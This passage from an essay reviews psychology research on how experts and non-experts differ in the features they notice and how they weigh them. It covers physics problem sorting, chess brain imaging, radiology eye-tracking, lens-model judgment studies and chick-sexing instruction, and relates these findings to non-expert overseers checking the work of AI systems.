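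In one of the problems, a block falls from a height onto a spring. One physicist read about the drop and suspected that the problem was about energy. She looked for clear starting and final states, found the final state in the spring's maximum compression, and set the energy at the top equal to the energy in the spring. A student read the same words, matched the falling block to a formula for gravity and the spring to a formula for springs, and set the two forces equal. But the forces are equal at the point where the block could rest on the spring, and a falling block goes past that point.

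Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The two groups chose many of the same words, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. The novices therefore seem to have noticed all the words that the experts used, but the groups differed in what they derived from them. Whether a derived feature is new or only a combination of old ones is a separate dispute.

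The sorting task is also limited because it shows only which features people used to make piles, not all the features they encoded. The undergraduates had studied the conservation of energy, and one of them mentioned it when asked to talk about slopes, though only at the end. Perhaps they noticed that some problems involved energy but thought the objects mattered more. Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three classes of more than a hundred students each. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they describe sorting by principle as only one of several indirect predictors of problem-solving skill.

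A memory test avoids most of this difficulty, because people don't have to choose a basis for sorting. *Expert-Novice Differences on a Recognition Memory Test of Physics Diagrams*, by Feil and Mestre, reports an experiment in which 18 physics graduate students and 18 novices, almost none of whom had taken college physics, looked at 20 simple diagrams for 10 seconds each. They described each diagram aloud but had no problem to solve. After five minutes of adding numbers, they saw 20 more diagrams and said whether each was identical to an earlier one or slightly different.

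Half of the possible changes affected the physics, such as turning the arrow that showed the direction of a push, and half affected only the appearance, such as swapping a square block and a round one. Experts were significantly better at detecting changes to the physics than changes to the appearance, while novices were about equally good at both. The descriptions show how this could happen. For one diagram, a novice described a force pushing a block up a wedge, while an expert described a block on a slope with a *horizontal* force, noting the arrow's direction, which anyone could see.

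This is stronger evidence than the piles, since nobody had asked these people what mattered. It doesn't completely rule out weighting, because people remember what they consider important, and a novice may have briefly registered the arrow's direction and then forgotten it. The distinction makes little difference for an overseer, who can't use a feature they have forgotten by the time they reach a verdict.

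### What the brain registers in passing

Brain imaging can detect a feature that people don't mention or later forget. In *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025) scanned 20 expert and 20 novice chess players while they looked at 40 boards and decided whether each was more advantageous than the one before. Half of the boards showed a checkmate, and each of these had a nearly identical version in which a single pawn was different and the checkmate no longer worked. The checkmates used five kinds of strategy, such as a mate by queen and rook or by knight and bishop.

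The researchers compared the boards in four steps.

1. For each board, they recorded the pattern of activity across a region of the brain.
2. They measured how much the patterns differed for each of the 780 possible pairs of boards.
3. They wrote down the differences they would expect if the region responded only to one property. For checkmate, the expected difference was 0 if both boards showed a checkmate or neither did, and 1 otherwise.
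4. They calculated how well the measured differences matched the expected ones.

A good match means that the region responds similarly to boards that share the property. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in the match for visual similarity, which paired each checkmate with a nearly identical board that was not checkmate. The match for strategy and checkmate was closer in experts in several regions, including parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. The strategy result is a little ambiguous because the strategies used different pieces and so looked different. The checkmate result is clearer because each checkmate looks more like its paired board than like most other checkmates. A brain that responded only to appearance could not have grouped the checkmates together.

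The checkmate result is also hard to explain by weighting. The players had to say which board was more advantageous, and checkmate wins the game. A novice who noticed a checkmate would be very unlikely to give it little weight, so the more natural explanation is that novices often didn't notice it.

All the novices knew the rules and could identify checkmates, though, so with time and a reason to look they could presumably have found most of them. The experiment shows what people encode while they compare a series of boards, not what they are able to encode. An overseer who skims a hundred answers is in a similar position to these novices, but one who has an hour for a single answer is not.

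Costantino and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the brain activity used. They broke down the variation between boards into independent components and calculated the *participation ratio*, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four components have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If their variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 100/52, or about 1.9, because one component accounts for most of the variance. In most regions, the ratio was lower in experts.

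Experts can encode features that novices don't and still have brain activity that varies in fewer ways, if they replace some features instead of adding to them. A player who sees forty boards as examples of a few familiar situations has fewer differences to keep track of than one who sees forty arrangements of pieces. *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, a fuller account of the chess imaging work, describes a shift from surface visual features to relations, but adds that experts keep the details they need for precise evaluation.

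Research on birdwatching, which has no rules like those of a game, gives a similar result. Duyck, Martens and colleagues (2021) asked 20 ornithologists and a control group to judge how similar birds were to one another and compared these judgments with their brain activity. The ornithologists made finer distinctions, agreed more with each other and changed their judgments more to suit the task. Their brain responses also differed more between birds and matched their judgments more closely. Most of these differences from the control group appeared in frontal regions, with some in the regions that process what objects look like. So a good part of the experts' advantage may arise after their brains have received much the same visual information as everyone else's, which is consistent with the results from the physics students who circled the right words.

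### Where doctors look

In 45% of the misses in Kundel and Nodine's eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, the radiologist looked at the nodule for some time without reporting it. Weighting could explain at most that 45%, because radiologists can't underrate a nodule they haven't recognized.

Even in those cases, the radiologist may have been unsure what they were looking at. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a study in which radiologists looked longer at harmless spots they wrongly reported than at real abnormalities they correctly reported. A long look can indicate difficulty as well as recognition, so the true share is probably a good deal lower.

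Apparent failures to look are also uncertain. Expert radiologists often seem to detect a cancer from their first impression of the whole image, before they look directly at it. So a radiologist who never looked directly at a nodule may still have seen something of it in their peripheral vision.

These misses were all by radiologists, so they show that experts often fail to encode a feature, but don't show whether non-experts fail more often. Studies of how people read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, compare experts with non-experts. A standard recording shows the heart from 12 angles, called leads, and different problems appear in different leads. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 studies with 573 participants. Experts went to the critical leads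 sooner and more directly than novices, who looked all over the recording. Experts also finished faster and were more accurate. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in 16 of the studies and high in the other three, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

People can look in different places and still encode the same features. *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise* (Brunyé, Carney and colleagues, 2014) reports a small pilot study in which seven doctors examined ten images of breast tissue. A specialist had marked the most informative region in each image, and a computer program had marked the region most likely to catch the eye. Three trainees looked at the eye-catching region nearly twice as often as two specialists did, and usually looked there first. But both groups looked at the informative region equally often, an average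 of 9.7 times per image, and their diagnoses were about equally accurate. Seven doctors are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to treat a messy pattern of eye movements as proof that someone didn't see a feature.

People can also look directly at a feature without noticing it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, and more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it. Memory tests are therefore better evidence of encoding than eye movements.

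### What experts leave out

Several results suggest that non-experts encode some features that experts don't, so they could have something to add. In Feil and Mestre's memory test, novices beat experts on two pairs of diagrams. Each diagram showed two blocks joined by a string over a pulley, with one block on each side of a double slope. In each pair, the blocks were level in one diagram, and one block was lower in the other. This difference has no effect on how the blocks move, and the experts apparently didn't encode it. The novices did, perhaps because the level version looks pleasingly symmetrical.

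Expertise can also make it easier to see the parts of a whole separately. Hsiao and Cottrell reported in 2009 that people who can't read Chinese tend to perceive a character as a whole, while experienced readers find it easier to attend to one part and ignore the rest. Like chess players who learn to see pieces in groups, these readers have learned the units that matter for their task.

Experts sometimes leave out features that matter. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which medical students and qualified anesthesiologists watched a video of a simulated operation and reported anything abnormal. When the patient's head moved, 38 of the 46 students noticed (83%), compared with 13 of the 31 anesthesiologists (42%). A tube into a vein was leaking at the same time, which 39% of the students and 23% of the anesthesiologists noticed. With groups this small, the difference in noticing the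 leak could easily be chance, but the difference in noticing the head movement is too large for that.

The anesthesiologists were probably watching for problems with the heart and breathing. Hults and colleagues suggest that novices may notice more of the unexpected because they have a less refined idea of what counts as noise, and so attend to things experts have learned to ignore. They also point out that many studies of this kind are hard to interpret. *Inattentional blindness* means missing a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In this study the viewers had to report abnormalities, so they expected something, and noticing one event might have led them to look for another. These objections affect the explanation for why people missed the movement, but not the finding that more of the experts missed it.

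Other studies found no difference, or the reverse. In a survey, 699 anesthesiologists and trainees viewed a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 reported it, and experience made little difference. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Unlike the gorilla, the gun was relevant to the observers' work. This may explain part of the pattern, since experts would be better at noticing unexpected things that their training has taught them to care about. But it can't be the whole explanation, because patients' movements matter to anesthesiologists too.

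An expert's task also affects what they encode. When 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large mass in the breast, just outside the area they were searching. More experienced radiologists were no more likely to report it. In another study, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Colleagues told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The doctors who missed these abnormalities already had the concepts needed to recognize them, as did the code reviewers who found more vulnerabilities when somebody mentioned security.

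How often people expect to see a target also affects whether they notice it. In a laboratory search task, untrained people found about 93% of targets when the targets appeared in 50% of images, but only about 70% when they appeared in 1%. Doctors also miss a larger share of abnormalities when these are as rare as they are in ordinary practice. Experts who check the work of a usually reliable AI system would face the same problem, and their expertise may not protect them from it.

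A non-expert who disagrees with an expert may have noticed something the expert missed. Suppose the programmer who rejects patches with race conditions ignores the text of error messages. A non-programmer might notice that one message shows a customer somebody else's balance. If researchers treat the programmer's verdict as correct, they will count the non-programmer's objection as a mistake, and training non-experts to agree with experts will teach them to stop raising such objections.

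## The view that experts and non-experts share features and weigh them differently

The view that experts and non-experts differ mainly in how they weigh features comes from studies in which people judge cases on paper. Psychologists who study judgment usually give a person a list of facts about each case, ask for a verdict and work out how much each fact affected it. They call each fact a *cue*, their name for a feature, and often present it as a number or a label. In one study, bank loan officers got five financial ratios for each of 60 companies and predicted which companies would go bankrupt. If two people read the same five ratios and reach different verdicts, they most likely weighted the ratios differently.

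*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the method to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who proposed using weighted sums to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied the theory in the 1950s. He argued that people can seldom observe what they want to know, such as whether a job candidate will succeed, so they infer it from loosely related cues. Kenneth Hammond applied this theory to clinicians' judgments, and in 1964 he and several colleagues expressed it as an equation.

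### The lens model equation

The *lens model* compares two weighted sums of the same cues, one that predicts the true outcome and one that predicts the judge's verdict. To build them, a researcher needs a set of cases with the value of each cue, the judge's verdict and the true outcome. The researcher fits one set of weights to the outcomes and another to the verdicts, then summarizes the comparison in five numbers.

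- *Achievement* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes.
- *Predictability* (Rₑ) is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is low when the cues don't contain much information about the truth.
- *Consistency* (Rₛ) is the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is low for a judge who gives different verdicts on identical cases.
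- *Matching* (G) is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the truth does.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained.

The lens model equation connects them:

achievement = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

To derive the equation, we scale the outcomes and the verdicts to a variance of 1, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Each outcome is a weighted sum of cues plus a remainder, and so is each verdict. The covariance therefore has four parts: one between the two sums, one between the two remainders, and two between each sum and the other's remainder. The last two are zero because fitting the weights by least squares leaves a remainder uncorrelated with every cue. The two sums have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ and a correlation of G, which gives the first term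 of the equation. The remainders have variances of 1 − Rₑ² and 1 − Rₛ² and a correlation of C, which gives the second.

Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.8 and Rₛ is 0.7. If C is 0, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. This judge weights the cues almost correctly but is only moderately accurate, because the cues are imperfect and the judge is inconsistent. If C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.13, and achievement rises to 0.63.

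C is the term most relevant to the question of unseen features. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) give two reasons why it might differ from zero. The researcher may have left out a cue that the judge uses, or the judge may use the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, for example by treating two symptoms as serious only when they occur together.

How the lens model treats an unseen feature depends on which cues the researcher lists. Suppose half of all patches are readable, half pass their tests and half have a race condition, all independently. As in the four-patch example, the truth is the expert's score, and the overseer likes readable code and doesn't see race conditions. With the weights from that example, the overseer's achievement is 0.25.

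If the researcher lists all three features, Rₑ is 1 and G is 0.25, so the problem seems to be the overseer's weights. If the researcher lists only readability and tests, G is 0.71 and Rₑ is 0.35 for the same overseer, so the main problem seems to be that patch quality is hard to predict. In the first analysis, the overseer's weight on race conditions is zero, as it would be for someone who noticed every race condition and didn't care. In the second, an expert who sees race conditions would have a C of 1, and only that number would show what the expert knows and the overseer doesn't.

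### Auditors, students and supplied cues

Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad compared professional auditors with accounting students on cases described by the same eight cues. Both groups based their judgments on about three cues, but only the auditors relied mainly on one. *How much information does an expert use?* (Shanteau, 1992) reviewed this and similar studies and concluded that experts use no more information than novices but are better at telling which information is relevant.

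This fits the weighting view well, but the experiment could hardly have produced evidence against it, because everyone received all eight cues with their values filled in. An auditor at work has to notice a fact before weighing it, and the experiment removed that step for the students. Even if the students would have overlooked five of the eight facts in a real set of accounts, the results would have looked the same.

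Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, criticized earlier research for giving auditors cues that the researchers had already chosen and measured. Ashton and Brown did this in a 1980 study, which found that experience had no significant effect on how well auditors judged a company's controls over its payroll. Most participants relied on whether different employees handled different steps of the process, which auditors learn to check in their first courses.

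Bonner tested the choice of cues and their weighting separately, using two tasks. In the first, auditors judged the risk that a company's own controls would miss an important error, a judgment auditors make from early in their careers. In the second, they judged the risk that the auditor's *analytical procedures*, which compare reported figures with expected figures, would miss such an error. Auditors with about two years of experience had made few judgments of the second kind.

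In the first experiment, 66 auditors from two firms marked each of 16 factors as relevant or irrelevant to one of the tasks. On the less familiar task, experienced auditors did better than inexperienced ones at the first firm but not at the second. Experienced auditors at both firms recognized the relevant factors equally well, but those at the second firm also marked many irrelevant ones as relevant. The first firm had a form for this task and detailed instructions on which factors mattered, so training may explain its advantage better than years of experience do. Recognizing a factor on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the test may have understated how much inexperienced auditors would overlook.

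In the second experiment, 64 other auditors rated the risk in 16 cases. Each case had five relevant cues, each either high or low. Since nobody knows the correct risk, Bonner used the lens model equation to compare pairs of auditors with each other, so G measured how closely two auditors agreed on the weights. On the familiar task, G averaged 0.74 among experienced auditors and 0.47 among inexperienced ones. On the less familiar task, the averages were 0.74 and 0.20, respectively.

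Here, people given identical cues used them differently, and the gap was wider on the task that the inexperienced had practiced less. This is better evidence for the weighting view than the eight-cue study, although agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and estimates of five weights from 16 verdicts are so imprecise that an erratic judge could appear to have unusual weights. It is also unclear whether people always encode the cues they are given as features. One cue in the less familiar task was the number of independent sources of data behind the auditor's expectations. A junior auditor can read that this number is high without understanding why independence matters, and will then give it a largely arbitrary weight. The researcher will record this as a misweighted cue, when the auditor lacks part of the concept.

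### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If a judge has reasonable weights but applies them inconsistently, a formula with the same weights should do better than the judge. Researchers in this field call replacing the judge with such a formula *bootstrapping*. They fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, so they don't need to know the true outcomes. The formula's correlation with the truth is G·Rₑ, because the formula is perfectly consistent and uses only the cues. In the example above, that correlation would be 0.72, compared with 0.50 or 0.63 for the judge.

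Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this happens. The formula wins if

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is what the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what the judge gains from whatever the formula leaves out. In the example, the judge does better than the formula only if C exceeds 0.50.

Goldberg tried this on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas' correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but clinicians at the time believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum ignores. The average C was only 0.08, so whatever patterns the psychologists saw didn't help them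 much. Averaging the judgments of all 29 gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement, the correlation between people's judgments and the true values, averaged 0.55, and formulas fitted to those judgments averaged 0.64. Matching, which measures how closely people's cue weights agree with the best weights, averaged 0.81 with a median of 0.91, so in the typical task people weighted the cues nearly correctly. They lost more accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently (consistency averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect) and because the cues themselves had limited predictive value.

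The comparison between experts and novices counts somewhat against the view that experts have better weights. Matching averaged 0.68 in the 27 tasks with experts and 0.83 in the 200 with novices. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the experts had harder tasks. After adjusting for this, they found no difference in matching, but the experts were more consistent. The adjustment can't fully correct for the differences between what experts and novices judged, since they mostly judged different things. Still, if better weighting were the main advantage of expertise, so many studies of weights should show some sign of it.

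*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people got feedback, because judges outside the laboratory rarely get any. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, formulas beat the judges they were modeled on by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the margins of error overlap. Under Goldberg's inequality, a smaller gain among experts could mean that they are more consistent, which leaves less for the formula to fix, or that they know things the formula omits. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages support both explanations, since C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices.

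The weighting view also predicts that people will improve if somebody tells them the right weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found some support for this in studies where people practiced a task. People improved more if they learned how the cues were related to the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people benefited from learning the outcome of each case or the weights they had been using.

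### How much the exact weights matter

Dawes also asked whether the judges' weights were worth copying at all. He and Corrigan took five sets of judgments and replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favor. They did this 10,000 times for each set. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows the correlation of each method's predictions with the outcomes.

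| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
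| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better than both. Similarly, the loan officers classified an average of 44.4 of the 60 companies correctly, while classifying by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 48 right.

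This is partly mathematical, because quite different weights give similar totals when cues point in the same direction. Even if two cues are unrelated, giving one twice the weight of the other produces scores that correlate at 0.80 with those from the reverse weighting. Weights fitted to outcomes also reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights on new cases. The statistician Howard Wainer found that equal weights are seldom much worse than fitted ones and often better.

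If random weights do as well as an expert's, a rough correction of misweighted features will often be enough, but the expert's skill must come from something other than the weights. Dawes thinks it comes from choosing the cues and knowing which way each one points. He writes that people, and especially experts, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it", and cites the chess master as an example. So one of the best-known results of research on weights supports the view that experts encode different features.

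In the patch example, if the overseer sees only readability and tests, perfect weights raise their correlation with the expert only from 0.25 to 0.35. If the overseer also notices race conditions, the correlation is 0.81 even when all three features get the same weight, with a minus sign for the race condition. The difference is this large because race conditions count heavily in the expert's score, and it would be small for a minor flaw.

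Equal weights require a list of cues that all matter and a known direction for each, and they assume that the effect of one cue doesn't depend on another. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) found that two stockbrokers who rated stocks on 11 factors often let the effect of one factor depend on another. Researchers on perceptual learning also disagree about whether such a combination counts as a new feature or just a way of weighting old ones.

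### Cues that judges have to find for themselves

Most lens model research has the same limitation as the study of auditors and students. The Brunswik Society (2022) notes that studies of individual judges usually use paper cases. Researchers try to give these cases the same correlations between cues as real cases, but take less care to make them resemble what the judge would actually see. Most of the judgments that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected also came from written profiles.

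Some studies did leave people to find the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth call cues *given* if the experimenter supplied their values, and *achieved* if the judge had to infer the values and often identify the cues as well. They compared 211 tasks with given cues to 40 with achieved cues.

| Average | Given cues | Achieved cues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
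| C | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Only the difference in C is statistically significant. Karelaia and Hogarth take it to mean that people who had to find their own cues relied on features the researchers hadn't included in their models.

Part of the difference reflects what the tasks allowed people to find. Many laboratory studies didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero in these cases. That is reasonable where an experimenter had computed the "truth" from the supplied cues plus random noise, because such a task gives a judge nothing else to discover. The extra information also added little on average. With the average values in the equation, a C of 0.13 adds about 0.05 to achievement.

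In tasks with more than three cues, people did better when they had to find the cues than when they were given them, with an average achievement of 0.62 compared with 0.46. They matched the true weights better (0.80 compared with 0.67) but were less consistent. Across all tasks, regardless of the number of cues, replacing judges with formulas brought a gain of 0.05 when people had to find the cues and 0.10 when they were given them. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that inferring the cues may be the key to good performance, whatever happens afterwards. The averages can't establish this, because they come from different tasks and different people.

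Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman showed doctors the same cases of skin disease in different forms. Doctors saw a photograph, a written list of every feature visible in the photograph, or the list followed by the photograph. Only some of the listed features were relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors still in training diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they saw the photograph afterwards.

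The trainees' improvement suggests that they had been overlooking features they could use once somebody pointed them out. The experienced doctors seem to have had a way of looking that led them to the relevant features, and the complete list interfered with it. A researcher who gave everyone only the list would therefore have underestimated the gap between the groups, because the list helped the trainees and hindered the experienced doctors.

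Larrick and Feiler report that researchers still disagree about whether experts use more cues than novices. When people think aloud, experts usually mention more and better cues. But the studies that find little difference tend to differ in the kinds of experts they study as well as in their methods. In a second 1992 paper, Shanteau observes that decision researchers mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts predict human behavior, while cognitive psychologists mostly studied fields such as physics. He attributes their conflicting conclusions to this difference. Another possible cause is that some studies supplied the cues, but the two explanations are hard to separate because clinical psychologists were usually the ones given cues on paper.

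### The pathologists who measured better than they judged

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, the judges had to find the features themselves. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded nine features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived.

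Dawes reports that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and that some correlations went in the wrong direction. But the features the same pathologists had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression formula. Luchins (2012) cites the study as an example of the "Goldberg paradox", in which a formal procedure makes more accurate decisions from an expert's data than the expert does.

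Inconsistency can't explain the result, because Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that formulas copying the pathologists' own weights did no better than the pathologists (a difference of −0.01). Only new weights, fitted to survival, made the features useful. The pathologists had encoded features that carried information about survival, since they wrote them down, but they weighted those features wrongly in their verdicts. This is one of the clearest cases of misweighting in the literature.

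It is less clear that the pathologists made a mistake. They rated the severity of the disease, but survival also depends on the patient's age, treatment and other things a slide doesn't show. Their ratings could therefore be accurate and still predict survival poorly.

If Einhorn's result is typical, expertise lies mainly in measuring the features, and a formula should combine them. *Making decisions from an interview* tested the use of a formula on a large set of structured interviews. A formula that combined the interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions predicted the outcome better than the interviewers' overall judgments did.

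For non-expert overseers, the more important claim is that they share experts' features, and Einhorn's study couldn't test it because no non-experts coded the slides. Someone who had never looked at lymph tissue would probably have produced codes close to guesswork. The trainee doctors are closer to a test, since they did better with a list of features that somebody else had compiled. Einhorn's study therefore supports the view that experts go wrong in how they weigh features, and it suggests that an organization with a few experts should ask them for measurements as well as verdicts. It gives no reason to think that non-experts could provide the same measurements.

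Non-experts can still supply the weights, as in a Denver dispute that Dawes describes. In 1974, the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Civil liberties groups and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets and recruited ballistics experts to support its position.

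Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers and the ballistics experts different questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and the policymakers said it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on these three points without saying which bullet they preferred. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one the police were using and also less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

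The equal weights probably mattered less than the ratings. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping power and risk of harm, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of the eight. Nobody could have identified those eight without the experts' measurements.

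## The view that non-experts can be shown or taught the features

In the Denver dispute, the policymakers relied on ballistics experts for every measurement. A third view of expertise is that non-experts could often make such observations themselves if somebody showed them what to look for. On this view, non-experts miss features mainly because they haven't been taught to see them, and a good teacher could explain in minutes what would otherwise take years of practice to learn.

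Showing someone a feature can have different results, though. Suppose a programmer tells the non-programmer that two processes can collide in the balance patch. The non-programmer may *accept* this on the programmer's word and reject the patch without understanding why. With a diagram, they may *see* the problem and trace for themselves how the balance ends up at 120. Or they may learn to *find* the next race condition without help.

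An overseer who can find race conditions on their own no longer needs the programmer. One who can recognize a race condition only when someone points it out still needs that help, but can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. If the overseer just takes the programmer's word, they are no better at judging patches than before, and a mistaken programmer will mislead them.

### A minute of instruction

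Some evidence for this view comes from chicken hatcheries. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females on the first day, before spending money on feed. The visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's rear opening. Professional sexers look at each bump for about half a second and sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

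The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over published photographs of the bumps used to sex chicks. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked a man who had sexed 55 million chicks to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. The sexer agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

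They turned this into a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A male's swelling looks round, "like a ball or watermelon", while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

People with no experience classified 60.5% of the photographs correctly before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. A comparison group at another university took the test twice without the sheet, and its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professional sexers averaged 72%.

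The instructed novices also came to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar compared how often each group classified each of the 18 photographs correctly. The correlation between novices and professionals was 0.21 before the instruction and 0.82 after it. This suggests that the novices had started to use the same feature as the professionals, since merely becoming more careful would not explain why they failed on the same pictures.

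Before the instruction, many novices seem to have assumed that a prominent bump meant a male. They did a little better than chance because the bump's size correlates with its shape, but they misjudged males with small bumps and females with large ones. A minute of instruction was probably enough because they already knew what "round" and "flat" meant and only needed to learn where to look and which contrast mattered. A similar sheet for code reviewers would have to explain much more, because a race condition has no fixed place in a program and no characteristic shape.

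The experiment also favored the novices in some ways. Biederman and Shiffrar found the rule partly by studying the same 18 photographs used in the test, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. The professionals had never worked from photographs. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure on the bump to see its shape better. All five misclassified a female whose bump looked convex only because of the camera angle. The photographs also came from a collection of rare and difficult types. If each type were weighted by how common it is, the instructed novices would be right about 90% of the time and the professionals 84%, which is well below professionals' accuracy at work.

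Even 90% accuracy would not be good enough for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer with 95% accuracy would have lost 80 cents on every hundred chicks. The professionals estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% and over three years to reach their best level, about 99.4%. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think an album of these types could have shortened the training, since none of the sexers remembered being taught with even a simple diagram. An overseer with a one-minute rule would likewise fall short if the most harmful flaws were also the rarest.

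Finding a rule that non-experts could use also took work. The sexers could describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", but it took two psychologists and a set of circled photographs to turn this into usable instructions. If experts can't say what they look at, nobody can teach it without considerable effort, however easy it would be to learn.

### Signs in plain sight

Doctors have names for the signs they look for but still overlook many of them. For *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman gave medical students and experienced internists photographs of patients' heads and shoulders. Each photograph clearly showed a key sign of the patient's disease, and three quarters came from textbooks.

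LeBlanc's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (2000), describes the procedure. Participants went through 15 cases three times, giving a diagnosis each time. They first had only a short case history, then also a photograph, and finally also a description of the signs visible in it, such as a drooping eyelid. The description raised accuracy by about 20%, although it mentioned nothing that wasn't already in the picture.

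This supports the idea that people miss features they could use. But the descriptions helped students and experts about equally, so the gap between the groups remained. Part of the experts' advantage must have come from something else, such as knowing what the signs mean. The result also doesn't show that anyone saw the signs, because a doctor who reads "drooping eyelid" can use those words without looking at the eyelid again. And some participants may have noticed the eyelid earlier without realizing that it was a medical sign.

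In a second experiment, students who had the correct diagnosis in mind reported 20% more of the visible signs than students told to avoid thinking of any diagnosis. They didn't report more signs that fit the disease but were absent from the picture, so they weren't just listing what they expected. When the researchers asked directly about particular signs, students rated the visible ones as equally likely to be present whether or not they had a diagnosis in mind. Students could apparently see the signs when asked about them, but often couldn't find them on their own.

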